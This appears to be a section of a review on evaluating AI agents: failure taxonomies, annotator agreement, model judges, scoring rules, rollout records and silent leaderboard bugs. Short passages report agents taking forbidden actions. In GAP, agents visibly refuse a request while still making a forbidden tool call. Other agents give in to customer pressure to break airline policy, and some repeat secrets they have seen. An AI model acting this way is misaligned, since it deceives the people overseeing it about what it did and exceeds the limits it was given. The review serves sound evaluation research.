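In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) based their categories on earlier research and applied them to 148 traces of web research and bug fixing. They marked 841 errors, recording the category, location, evidence and impact of each. They added constraints to the prompt in the coding tasks, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. The frequencies in *TRAIL* therefore do not show how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

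AgentRx bases its failure taxonomy on failed rollouts from three systems: a customer-service agent on τ-bench; Flash, which diagnoses cloud incidents; and Magentic-One, a general system for web and file tasks. Three annotators described every failure in their own words and merged similar descriptions until new rollouts produced no new kinds of failure. Barke and colleagues then froze the definitions and applied them to 45 more rollouts from MAST and Who&When.

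| Taxonomy | Categories |
|---|---|
| AgentBench (5) | Completed; context limit exceeded; invalid format; invalid action; task limit exceeded |
| UniACE (6) | *Decisions:* parsing failure; tool invocation error; reasoning deficit. *Execution:* iteration limit exceeded; context overflow; timeout |
| MAST (14) | *System design:* disobeys task specification; disobeys role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; unaware of termination conditions. *Misalignment between agents:* conversation reset; fails to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignores another agent's input; mismatch of reasoning and action. *Verification:* premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |
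| TRAIL (20) | *Reasoning:* text-only hallucination; tool-related hallucination; poor information retrieval; misinterpreted tool output; incorrect problem identification; tool selection error; formatting error; instruction non-compliance. *System execution:* incorrect tool definition; environment setup error; rate limiting; authentication error; service error; resource not found; resource exhaustion; timeout. *Planning and coordination:* context handling failure; resource abuse; goal deviation; task orchestration error |
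| AgentRx (9) | Instruction or plan adherence failure; invention of new information; invalid invocation; misinterpretation of tool output; intent–plan misalignment; under-specified user intent; intent not supported; guardrails triggered; system failure |

AgentRx also has a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category. A failure counts as an invalid invocation if the agent made a tool call with actual arguments, the tool reported an error in their format, the cause was not a network problem, and it was not a login page or similar block. The last two conditions separate this category from system failures and guardrails, which can look much the same in a trace. If no category fits, the labeller can choose "inconclusive" and must then describe the failure.

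### Where the categories do not correspond

The table below gives the nearest category in each taxonomy for some common failures.

| Failure | AgentBench | UniACE | MAST | TRAIL | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Invalid format or action | Parsing failure or tool invocation error | — | Formatting error | Invalid invocation |
| Misread tool output | — | Reasoning deficit | — | Misinterpreted tool output | Misinterpretation of tool output |
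| Ignored instruction | — | Reasoning deficit | Disobeys task specification | Instruction non-compliance | Instruction or plan adherence failure |
| Repetition until the limit | Task limit exceeded | Iteration limit exceeded | Step repetition | Resource abuse | — |
| Unavailable service | — | Timeout, in some cases | — | Service error | System failure |
| No check of the result | — | Reasoning deficit | No or incomplete verification | — | Adherence failure, if the plan required a check |
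| Missing information from the user | — | Reasoning deficit | Fails to ask for clarification | — | Under-specified user intent |

Converting one team's counts into another's categories therefore usually requires relabelling the rollouts. UniACE's "reasoning deficit" covers four of the seven rows and made up 32% to 72% of the labels for the four recent models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The published percentages are not detailed enough to split that share into AgentRx's categories. Barke and colleagues ran their automatic labeller on 1,022 MAST traces, and 7.6% received an AgentRx label that has no counterpart in MAST.

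Some gaps exist because the taxonomies describe different systems. MAST assumes that the agents share a process, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context. Its taxonomy has no counterpart for three MAST categories, including step repetition, and MAST has no counterpart for its category of capabilities that other agents never discover. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers failures that set off no alarm and that people noticed only hours to months later. A taxonomy built from failed benchmark tasks largely misses these failures because they don't show up as failed tasks.

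The percentages are also calculated from different totals. UniACE reports each category's share of all labels, and one rollout can have several labels. If 100 failed rollouts all involve a reasoning deficit and 60 of them also exceed the step limit, reasoning deficits make up 62.5% of the labels even though they occur in every failure. AgentRx assigns exactly one category to each rollout, based on its critical step. TRAIL labels every error it finds, an average of 5.7 per trace.

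Even with a detailed checklist, the refund example is hard to place. AgentRx's category for misinterpreted output seems to fit step 5 because it includes cases where the agent considered only part of the output, but the agent read everything it received. The checklist for under-specified user intent also fits, because the agent went ahead without a required piece of information (the latest order's number) that was missing from all the evidence so far. A labeller who followed the three questions literally would choose that label, even though it would be misleading because the customer's request was clear.

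### Measuring agreement

The percentage of rollouts on which two labellers agree can be misleading, since people who label at random also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c a_c b_c.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of rollouts that the two labellers put in category $c$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if they assigned categories independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

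Suppose that two people agree on 80 of 100 failed rollouts and that both put 50% in one category, 30% in another and 20% in a third. Then

$$p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 0.68.$$

If both had instead put 90% in one category and 5% in each of the others, $p_e$ would be 0.815, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.08. With those frequencies, 80% agreement is possible only if the two never agree on a rare category.

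Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.8 as near-perfect agreement. With three or more labellers, they average the kappas for each pair or use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. A kappa for four broad categories is not directly comparable with one for fourteen narrow ones.

### Have other teams repeated the labelling?

| Taxonomy | Original labellers | Agreement | Labelling by another team |
|---|---|---|---|
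| MAST | Six experts | κ = 0.88 | People applied four derived categories to other traces (Fleiss' κ = 0.62) |
| TRAIL | Four people with software expertise | "High", on 63 traces | Four models relabelled 117 of the traces (κ = 0.52 against the experts) |
| AgentRx | Three annotators | κ = 0.87 to 0.93, on 30 rollouts | No known case |
| UniACE | A language model | Measured for success or failure only | No known case |

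The high figures for MAST and AgentRx come from favourable conditions. MAST's annotators reached 0.88 after rounds of comparing labels and refining the definitions, so they shared an understanding that the written definitions may not capture. AgentRx's 30 rollouts came from the three systems that had shaped its categories. With so few rollouts, a kappa of 0.9 has a margin of error of about ±0.12. For UniACE, Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 between their judge model and people, but this measures agreement on whether a task succeeded, not on why it failed.

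*Repair or Resample?* (2026) comes closest to an outside test of MAST with human annotators, though it reduces the taxonomy to four categories. Annotators with backgrounds in software engineering practised on reference examples, and three of them then labelled each rollout independently. Their Fleiss' kappa for the main category was 0.62, well below MAST's 0.88 even though they had fewer categories to choose from. The comparison is imperfect because the traces and definitions differed. All three annotators chose the same step for intervention in 74% of rollouts, and at least two did in 96%.

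*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, applied all 14 MAST categories and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label. For comparison, it cites the 94% agreement (kappa 0.77) between MAST's automatic labeller and human experts. The 87.5% would correspond to a kappa of 0.87 if all 14 categories were equally common, or 0.75 if chance agreement were 50%.

In an outside test of TRAIL, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had a panel of four language models apply its 20 categories and compared the results with the expert labels. Kappa was 0.52, even though labels had to match only on the broad area of failure. This score may reflect weak labellers as much as unclear categories. But the same panel reached 0.68 with categories that Cemri and colleagues' software had generated from the traces, so the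 wording of the categories seems to matter.

None of these studies had new people relabel the original traces with the original definitions, which a reproduction would require. Relabeling would not take very long. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per rollout, so one person could relabel 50 rollouts in about 18 hours.

Annotators would still disagree on some labels even with perfect definitions. Who&When's three expert annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably choose different steps because they assume different correct strategies. Its dataset keeps each annotator's view, so users can see which steps all annotators blame and which only some do. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead divided the traces among three annotators, who settled the uncertain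 ones together. All its final labels are unanimous, but agreement reached through discussion does not predict whether another team would choose the same labels.

### Labels from language models

Reading the traces of Barke and colleagues' 170 rollouts took 62.5 hours, and a large evaluation can produce thousands of failures, so most teams will want a model to do the labelling.

Early results were poor. On Who&When, the best method in 2025 named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. On TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 11%, for giving the right category at the right location. For the web research traces, Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard lists its scores as 54.6% for location alone and 18.3% for location and category together.

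Newer methods divide the work of judging a trace. The software in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) judges each part separately. Its location accuracy on TRAIL was up to 3.5 times the best earlier result, and the same model located errors several times more accurately this way than when it judged a whole trace at once. The software's output does not use TRAIL's categories, so another language model translates it before scoring. Anyone reproducing the result also needs that translator.

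AgentRx's software first turns tool descriptions, policies and earlier steps into specific checks. If an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirts are available, one check recounts the available shirts in the tool's output. The judge, GPT-5, then reads the trace and a log of failed checks.

| Source of rollouts | Median steps | Exact step, judge alone (%) | Exact step, with AgentRx (%) | Category, with AgentRx (%) |
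|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 65.9 |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 |

These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because each is the best of several configurations, and the best configuration for steps was not always the best for categories. Accuracy on Flash is high largely because its rollouts are short, so a random guess would often be right. However, perfect accuracy is not realistic if people disagree about the step, and stronger models than GPT-5 are now available.

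The judge was wrong about half the time, and its mistakes were spread unevenly across the types of failure, so its overall profile of failures was unreliable too. According to the human labels, under-specified user intent was the most common cause of failure on τ-bench, accounting for 13 of 39 rollouts. With the checklist, the judge labeled none of these 13 correctly, with or without the log of failed checks. A team that relied on it would have missed the largest group of failures.

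Labels also depend on the judge. When Barke and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout, the best category accuracy fell from 47% to 28% on τ-bench and from 66% to 41% on Flash. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three judges the same final responses and correct answers, and the judges still disagreed about the causes of failure. They did not see the traces, so they could also miss failures that were obvious during the run, such as a task that never finished properly.

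More recent models may agree more on plain errors. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search multi-agent traces, including 1,048 from MAST, for what it calls implicit failures. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled a sample of 90. They disagreed mainly about how finely to divide the failures and where each began and ended.

In a human audit of 45 traces from the same study, both auditors accepted 64 of the 73 labels they reviewed, and they never both rejected one. They also found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of those were found by both. People agree much more readily on whether an existing label is right than on which failures are missing, so an audit that only reviews existing labels will overstate the labeller's reliability.

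### Model or scaffold

Researchers can also estimate blame by comparing whole sets of rollouts. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four scaffolds with four models on matched tasks and added two fixed pairings for reference, for a total of 52,168 rollouts on six benchmarks.

They separate solving a task from finishing properly. A rollout is a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves the grader something to score, whether or not the answer is right. An agent that crashes after writing a correct fix may earn the point without a valid completion, while one that submits a wrong fix has completed validly. The valid completion rates can then be divided into the effects of the model, the scaffold and their particular combination. For model $m$ in scaffold $h$, the effect of the combination is

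$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot},$$

where $v$ is the valid completion rate and a dot means an average over all models or scaffolds. An invented example has two of each:

| Valid completions (%) | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Mean | 85 | 75 | 80 |

Model A in scaffold 2 is 10 points below the overall mean. The model accounts for none of this, because its average equals the overall mean. Scaffold 2 accounts for 5 points, because its average is 5 points below the overall mean. The remaining 5 points come from this particular pairing of model and scaffold ($70 - 80 - 75 + 80 = -5$).

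In the real data, the effects of particular model-scaffold combinations changed sign between benchmarks, and the ranking of scaffolds varied with the model and the benchmark. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, was the best scaffold overall across models. The results suggest that attributing a failure to the model or the scaffold alone is often too simple, since a combination can fail in ways that one would not predict from the average of either part.

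The method has limits as a way of assigning blame for failures. The effects depend on which models and scaffolds are compared, so replacing model B could change model A's figures. A broken task that every agent fails affects all combinations equally, so it cancels out of $\Delta$. An average also doesn't show why a single rollout failed.

To find out why a single rollout failed, a team can change one part of the system and run the task again. If a refund agent succeeds in one of ten attempts with a truncated list of orders and in nine of ten with the full list, the truncation clearly matters. But a better model might also succeed with the truncated list by asking whether there were more orders. When fixing either the list or the model would be enough, no experiment can identify a single responsible part, so a taxonomy needs a rule for such cases.

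### What to release with a taxonomy

Category names alone are not enough for another team to repeat the labelling. It also needs the following:

- **Definitions:** what each category includes and excludes, whether a label describes a symptom, an error or a responsible part, and whether a rollout can have more than one.
- **Boundary cases:** a rule for each pair of categories that labellers confused. The refund example would need one such as: "If the scaffold removed output without notice, label the scaffold."
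- **Labelled examples:** complete traces with the evidence for each label, including some difficult ones.
- **Independent labels:** each person's labels from before any discussion, so that others can calculate the agreement themselves. The release for *Repair or Resample?* contains both initial and final labels, with the reasons for them.
- **The classifier:** its full prompt, the exact model and settings, what it sees of each rollout, and its accuracy for each category on human labels.
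- **The count:** how many rollouts failed, how many were labelled, and whether percentages refer to rollouts or labels. Failures that a team drops before scoring will be missing from the breakdown too.

AgentRx covers much of this, with its checklist printed in full and its labelled rollouts and code available for download.

### Shared or local categories

A standard taxonomy lets teams compare their failures and use one set of labelled examples across many projects. The objection is that a list written in advance will miss failures specific to a domain. Cemri and colleagues, some of whom also developed MAST, give the example of a programming agent that chooses a greedy algorithm where the problem requires dynamic programming, a failure for which MAST has no category.

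AdaMAST generates a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces. Language models propose categories, and four of the models then label traces that were not used to write the taxonomy. If their average agreement (kappa) on broad areas of failure is below 0.75, the software revises the categories and tries again.

Taxonomies for six domains had little in common. Their average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared categories divided by the number that appear in either list) was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 20 categories that share five. The overlap rose to 0.50 when Cemri and colleagues grouped the categories into broad families. Some of the difference between the taxonomies may come from the generator rather than the domains, since the generator could also produce two different lists from the same traces.

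AgentRx's human labels show a similar pattern with far fewer categories. Under-specified user intent accounted for a third of the failures on τ-bench and none on Magentic-One. Guardrails such as login pages and safety blocks caused a fifth of the failures on Magentic-One and none on τ-bench.

The practical gain from local categories seems modest so far. Cemri and colleagues had Claude Code check its own work against a list of failures during 150 attempts at SWE-bench tasks. It succeeded in 64.0% of attempts without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with the generated taxonomy. The last two figures differ by five attempts. SWE-agent solved one more task out of 50 with the generated taxonomy than with MAST. Chance could explain both differences.

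Local categories are also harder to compare over time. AdaMAST can merge, add and rename categories as an agent changes, which keeps them relevant to the people improving it. But a drop in failures in one category may then mean only that its definition has changed. Each revision needs a version number, and comparing two periods requires relabelling the old traces with the new categories.

A team can use both local and shared failure categories if it assigns each local category to one broad, shared family. For example, mistaking an old order for the latest could be a local category under "misread tool output". The team would use the local categories to improve its agent and publish the shared ones for comparison. The shared families must be narrow enough to be informative, and "reasoning deficit" is too broad. People who did not write the families also need to test them. Until then, a difference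 between two teams' failure profiles may reflect their labelling as much as their agents.

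## Graders, scoring rules and run records

Teams can disagree about whether a rollout failed as well as why. They apply the grader and the reporting rule after the agent finishes, so two teams can publish different scores for the same rollouts.

### Which attempts count

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60, gives a wrong answer on 24 and ends without an answer on 10. The other 6 rollouts crash because a server fails. On 5 of the 60 solved tasks, the agent also breaks a rule, for example by changing a booking without asking the customer.

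| Reporting rule | Calculation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task, and fail anything but a correct answer | 60/100 | 60.0 |
| Leave out crashes | 60/94 | 63.8 |
| Leave out crashes and missing answers | 60/84 | 71.4 |
| Count every task, and also fail rollouts that break a rule | 55/100 | 55.0 |

A paper could call any of these four figures the agent's accuracy.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, give a real example from SWE-bench Verified. Two public submissions, from SWE-agent and from another bug-fixing system called Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch (a proposed change to the code) for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. Totals of 116 and 194 solved tasks fit both gaps:

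| Missing patches | SWE-agent (%) | Agentless (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2 | 194/500 = 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Excluded | 116/450 = 25.8 | 194/496 = 39.1 | 13.3 |

The choice of rule accounts for only 2.3 points of the gap, and Agentless scores higher under both rules. Which rule is fairer depends on why the patches are missing. A server crash is not evidence against the agent, but if the agent ran out of budget or gave up, leaving out the task rewards it for not answering. Under that rule, an agent that submitted only one patch would score 100% if the patch was correct. The safest practice is to keep all 500 tasks in the main score and report the number of crashes and missing patches next to it, so that readers can calculate the alternative scores.

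### What evaluation code does with failed runs

Masters and colleagues checked whether evaluation software reports how many runs failed, hit an error or were skipped. They read the code of 50 popular repositories as it stood in April 2026, including benchmarks, evaluation libraries and frameworks for training agents. A repository qualified only if its own code computed a score that a paper might cite. None of the 50 showed these counts beside the score.

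| What the code does with failures | Entries |
|---|---|
| Shows them beside the score | 0 |
| Logs them somewhere, but not beside the score | 9 |
| Drops them with no visible count | 31 |
| Lets them change the headline score without notice | 11 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, handles failures differently in two of its parts.

An unreadable rating or a task error can raise a score in one codebase and lower it in another. FastChat runs MT-Bench, a test in which a language model rates chat answers. If a rating is unreadable, FastChat records −1 and later removes that answer from the average. OpenAI's evals library instead gives an unreadable verdict the lowest score on the scale. AgentBench calculates accuracy only over tasks that finished without an error, while the benchmark code of Aider, a coding assistant, counts tasks with errors as failures.

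In SWE-bench, how a task is scored when its container times out during testing can depend on the tool. The official runner, according to its code, counts the task as a failure. SWE-agent and the smaller, related mini-swe-agent can omit the task from the submission file, which removes it from the denominator. The training library verifiers retries some steps and may recover the task.

The audit shows that the code can distort scores, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in published results. All these rules give the same result if no run crashes, but a reader who sees only a score can't tell whether any did. The sample was also chosen deliberately, so the findings may not hold for agent software in general.

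Masters and colleagues list 37 discrepancies between reporting conventions, of which 22 concern task success, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 timing. In one case, the same request to a Claude model is counted as 260,421 or 130,213 input tokens, depending on how the software treats cached text.

The list is weaker evidence than its total suggests. Only 5 of the 37 cases compare two ways of scoring exactly the same output, API call or rollout. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports for the same model and workload, and some differences have little to do with reporting. The list includes the MMLU gap for LLaMA-65B, although the prompts differed too. It also includes a comparison of two training programs that took 5,189 and 1,657 seconds, a gap that mostly reflects the second program's greater speed.

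### Regrading the same outputs

A cleaner test uses outputs other teams have already published and changes only the scoring rule. Masters and colleagues did this for several benchmarks without running any agents.

| Benchmark | What stayed fixed | What changed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Generated programs | Code that extracts and runs the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science questions | Generated answers | Code that extracts the answer | 1.0 |
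| BrowseComp, hard web searches | Final answers | Fixed rules or a model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Tool calls | Comparison of the database or of the actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions | Submissions | Result needed to pass | 20.9 |

On τ-bench, one scoring rule compares the final database with the correct one, while others compare the agent's actions with a reference list. An agent that makes the right booking through a different sequence of actions can pass under the first rule and fail under the others. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher depends on the rule.

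On MLE-bench, 34.2% of submissions pass if they only have to beat the median competitor, and 13.3% pass if they need a gold medal. If a team publishes the first figure as its "pass rate" without defining the term, another team may mistakenly compare it with the second.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as evaluations become more complex. This is plausible because there are more ways to define success for a long rollout than for a short answer. But the size of each difference also depends on which rules they chose to compare. Requiring a gold medal instead of an above-median result would lower the pass rate in a simple competition too. The small differences on HumanEval and GPQA show that independently written graders can agree closely when success has a precise definition.

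### When the judge is a model

Many tasks have no test suite or reference database, so evaluators ask a language model to read the trace and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the built-in grader of τ²-bench on 2,160 rollouts. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls but not the reference answer. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a rollout twice, but it agreed with the built-in grader on only 56.2% of rollouts. It passed 929 of the 1,007 rollouts that the grader failed. A team that checked only whether the judge repeated its own verdicts would have considered it highly reliable.

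In one rollout, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the airline's policy does not allow this. The conversation is polite and ends smoothly, and the judge passes it.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 rollouts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im then gave several judges the full conversations:

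| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success (%) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct rollouts failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in grader | 81.8 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58.0 | 0 | 40 |

A rule that passes every rollout would agree with the human labels 56.8% of the time, and the weakest judge was barely better. The stronger model was more accurate, but the policy document made it so strict that it failed most of the correct rollouts. Eleven forbidden changes is a small sample, and the two annotators work for the same organisation. They also often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of 0.31 even after they had agreed on a narrower definition, so the human labels are an unreliable standard for judging policy compliance.

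Other studies report much better judges. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, the judge agreed with people on whether the agent had succeeded in 89% of 128 rollouts, with a kappa of 0.77. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on samples of a few dozen subgoals. Both evaluations broke tasks into specific criteria or subgoals, which may be easier to judge than whether a whole conversation went well.

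Judges that largely agree on the order of rollouts may still give them different scores. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen and a Gemini model scored the same 2,070 rollouts. On one measure their scores had a correlation of 0.92, but Qwen's average was 0.43 and Gemini's was 0.60. A team that reran the evaluation with Gemini instead of Qwen could therefore see the average rise by 0.17 even though the agent had not changed. To reproduce a score, another team needs the same details about the judge as it would need about a model that labels failures.

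### What a rollout card contains

Masters and colleagues argue that teams should treat the rollout records, rather than the score, as the thing to be reproduced. Their proposed format, the rollout card, complements the disclosure template of Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which describes the setup of a run but not what happened in it. A card has four parts:

- **The rollout record:** the task and environment, every message and tool call, the results, the files produced, the timing, and the final status. A crash is an entry in the record, so it can't vanish from the log.
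- **The reporting rules:** the name, version and settings of every procedure that produced a published score.
- **A drops manifest for each rule:** a list of what the rule read and what it left out.
- **The limits of the release:** anything the team has removed or restricted, and the reason.

The record is a set of plain text files that other software can read without the original evaluation runner. The event and change logs are append-only, so a correction adds a line instead of overwriting an old one.

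A drops manifest for SWE-agent's score with missing patches excluded might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Fields read | Submitted patch, test results |
| Rollouts excluded | 50 of 500, because they had no patch |
| Fields not read | Tool calls, timing, token use |
| Questions the score cannot answer | Why patches are missing, what each fix cost |

Software can fill in the first three rows by logging which fields and rollouts the scoring script opens. The author has to write some of the last row by hand, and may forget something.

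Masters and colleagues built the format into ERGON, an open-source system for training agents, and converted 21 existing public datasets. Only 11 of these contain complete multi-step traces. The others have less detail, and four of them contain no real traces, only data such as labels, submissions and partial logs. Storage is usually a minor problem. The 1,980 τ-bench rollouts take up 180 megabytes, but 1,056 MAESTRO runs need more than 4 gigabytes.

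### Silent errors on two leaderboards

A complete record is useful only if the software that produced it worked. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu recalculated results from two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, using their published files and without running any agents. Liu found four errors or inconsistencies, none visible in the scores.

**Rollouts that nobody graded.** HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower, which suggests that a general-purpose agent pays a high price in accuracy. The actual sequence of events was this:

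1. τ-bench's grader runs only when a rollout formally ends. That happens when the agent hands the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The Generalist finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits.
3. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never starts.
4. HAL stores the missing grade as zero, which looks like a failure.

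The grader had run on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's rollouts but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions in a copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied overall.

Most of that gain came from tasks that only require looking things up. τ-bench passes such a rollout if the database is unchanged, even if the agent did little. On tasks that require changing the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The comparison is still fair, because Tool-Calling benefited from the same lenient rule, but 43% is a generous estimate of the Generalist's ability. The missing grades may also affect research based on HAL's data, such as Hardy and colleagues' estimates of how much scaffolds agree.

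HAL's logging software records some model calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's own client, and HAL added up both records. Reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 cost $74.99 but appears on the leaderboard at $149.98. Because only some costs were doubled, one agent can look more expensive than another on the leaderboard when it isn't.

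Some of HAL's τ-bench records include actions the agent never took. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by replaying the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds the replayed actions to the agent's list, and HAL saved the combined list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record shows the entire correct solution. Anyone who used these lists to classify failures or train a model would have treated some of the grader's actions as the agent's.

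**New grades for old rollouts.** τ²-bench lets users regrade saved rollouts after an update, so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tested this on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced fixes to the grader | Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and two models swapped places |
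| Telecom | A check misidentified four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking fixes were legitimate, and the developers had warned that scores from before and after the fixes were not comparable. The telecom result came from a bug. The software detects a special mode by the agent's name, and four files used a slightly different name. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of them failed. The program issued warnings but still printed a score.

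Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three, added notes to the leaderboard and replied on 7 October. In the notes, they warn that costs are overstated by uneven amounts, that the Generalist's scores are lower bounds, and that users should remove the reference actions from the traces. The costs, scores and archived files had not changed by early November. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

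Liu found these errors by recalculating the published figures from more detailed records. A successful reproduction would not have exposed them, because running the same code again can produce the same doubled cost. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the run listed at $149.98 has a tick, which means HAL's team had reproduced the result.

### What records reveal that scores hide

Published records also let other researchers investigate questions that the original team did not. GAP is a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Masters and colleagues looked at the tool calls that accompanied the 4,855 responses whose text GAP had labelled safe. In 1,002 cases (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden call, and in 997 of those it had also visibly refused the request. A safety score based only on the text would have counted all 1,002 as safe. The title of the paper that introduced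 GAP already states that safe text doesn't guarantee safe tool calls, but the released labels let Masters and colleagues count the cases without running new rollouts.

Records can also expose faults in the tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined traces from 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. Language models flagged rollouts that seemed to deserve a different grade, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. HAL's team now lists known problems in 24 tasks on its *Benchmark* page and offers the other 26 as a separate set.

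Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, because it halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number solved reliably. That number averaged 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25. Removing the tasks is the right correction if they are impossible. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost always failed, so they were less likely to find faults that let wrong answers pass. Correcting those faults would have lowered the score.

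The traces also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### Where records fall short

Rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. A team could run an agent five times and publish a flawless card for the best run. The drops manifest would list everything the reporting rule excluded from that run, but it wouldn't mention the other four runs. Readers could detect the omission only if the team had announced its plan in advance or somebody else had a log of every run.

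Traces may also contain private data. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording the work of coding agents, examined five months of one developer's logs. It found 1,326 records with strings that looked like passwords or access keys, in 16 of 45 sessions. Deleting the developer's prompts before publication would have removed only 44 of these records. The rest were in the agents' messages and tool calls, because agents repeat secrets they have seen.

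Automatic filters catch some of the secrets in traces but miss others. In *Federation over Harness* (2026), a search for known patterns found 10 secrets in a set of traces, and a language model then found 3 more. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* took a more cautious approach. Its tasks all came from public benchmarks, its browser had no personal history, and each trace was filtered automatically and then inspected by hand. A company that tests agents on real customer data can't limit itself to public tasks. For such cases, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving only independent evaluators access.

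Publishing traces can also leak a benchmark's answers into future training data. HAL encrypts its traces, presumably for this reason, but it also publishes the script that decrypts them. The encryption may keep the text out of automatic web collection, but anyone who wants the text can still decrypt it.

People can misread accurate records. Liu's first count of ungraded rollouts wrongly included 73 that the grader had scored, because Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Liu later posted a correction. Other researchers could check both counts because the traces and Liu's scripts were public.

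### Checks that would have caught the errors

Both papers propose checks that a team can publish with its score. Liu estimates that each check in *Silent Instrument Errors* would take only a few lines of code.

| Check | Proposed by | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of failed and skipped runs | Masters and colleagues | 50 missing patches for SWE-agent and 4 for Agentless |
| Name and version of the reporting rule | Masters and colleagues | Different definitions of success on τ-bench and MLE-bench |
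| Drops manifest | Masters and colleagues | Unreadable ratings that FastChat leaves out of its average |
| Share of rollouts graded | Liu | 51% for the Generalist and 98% for Tool-Calling |
| Ratio of all logged token use to use in the outermost layer | Liu | A ratio of exactly 2 in runs with doubled costs |
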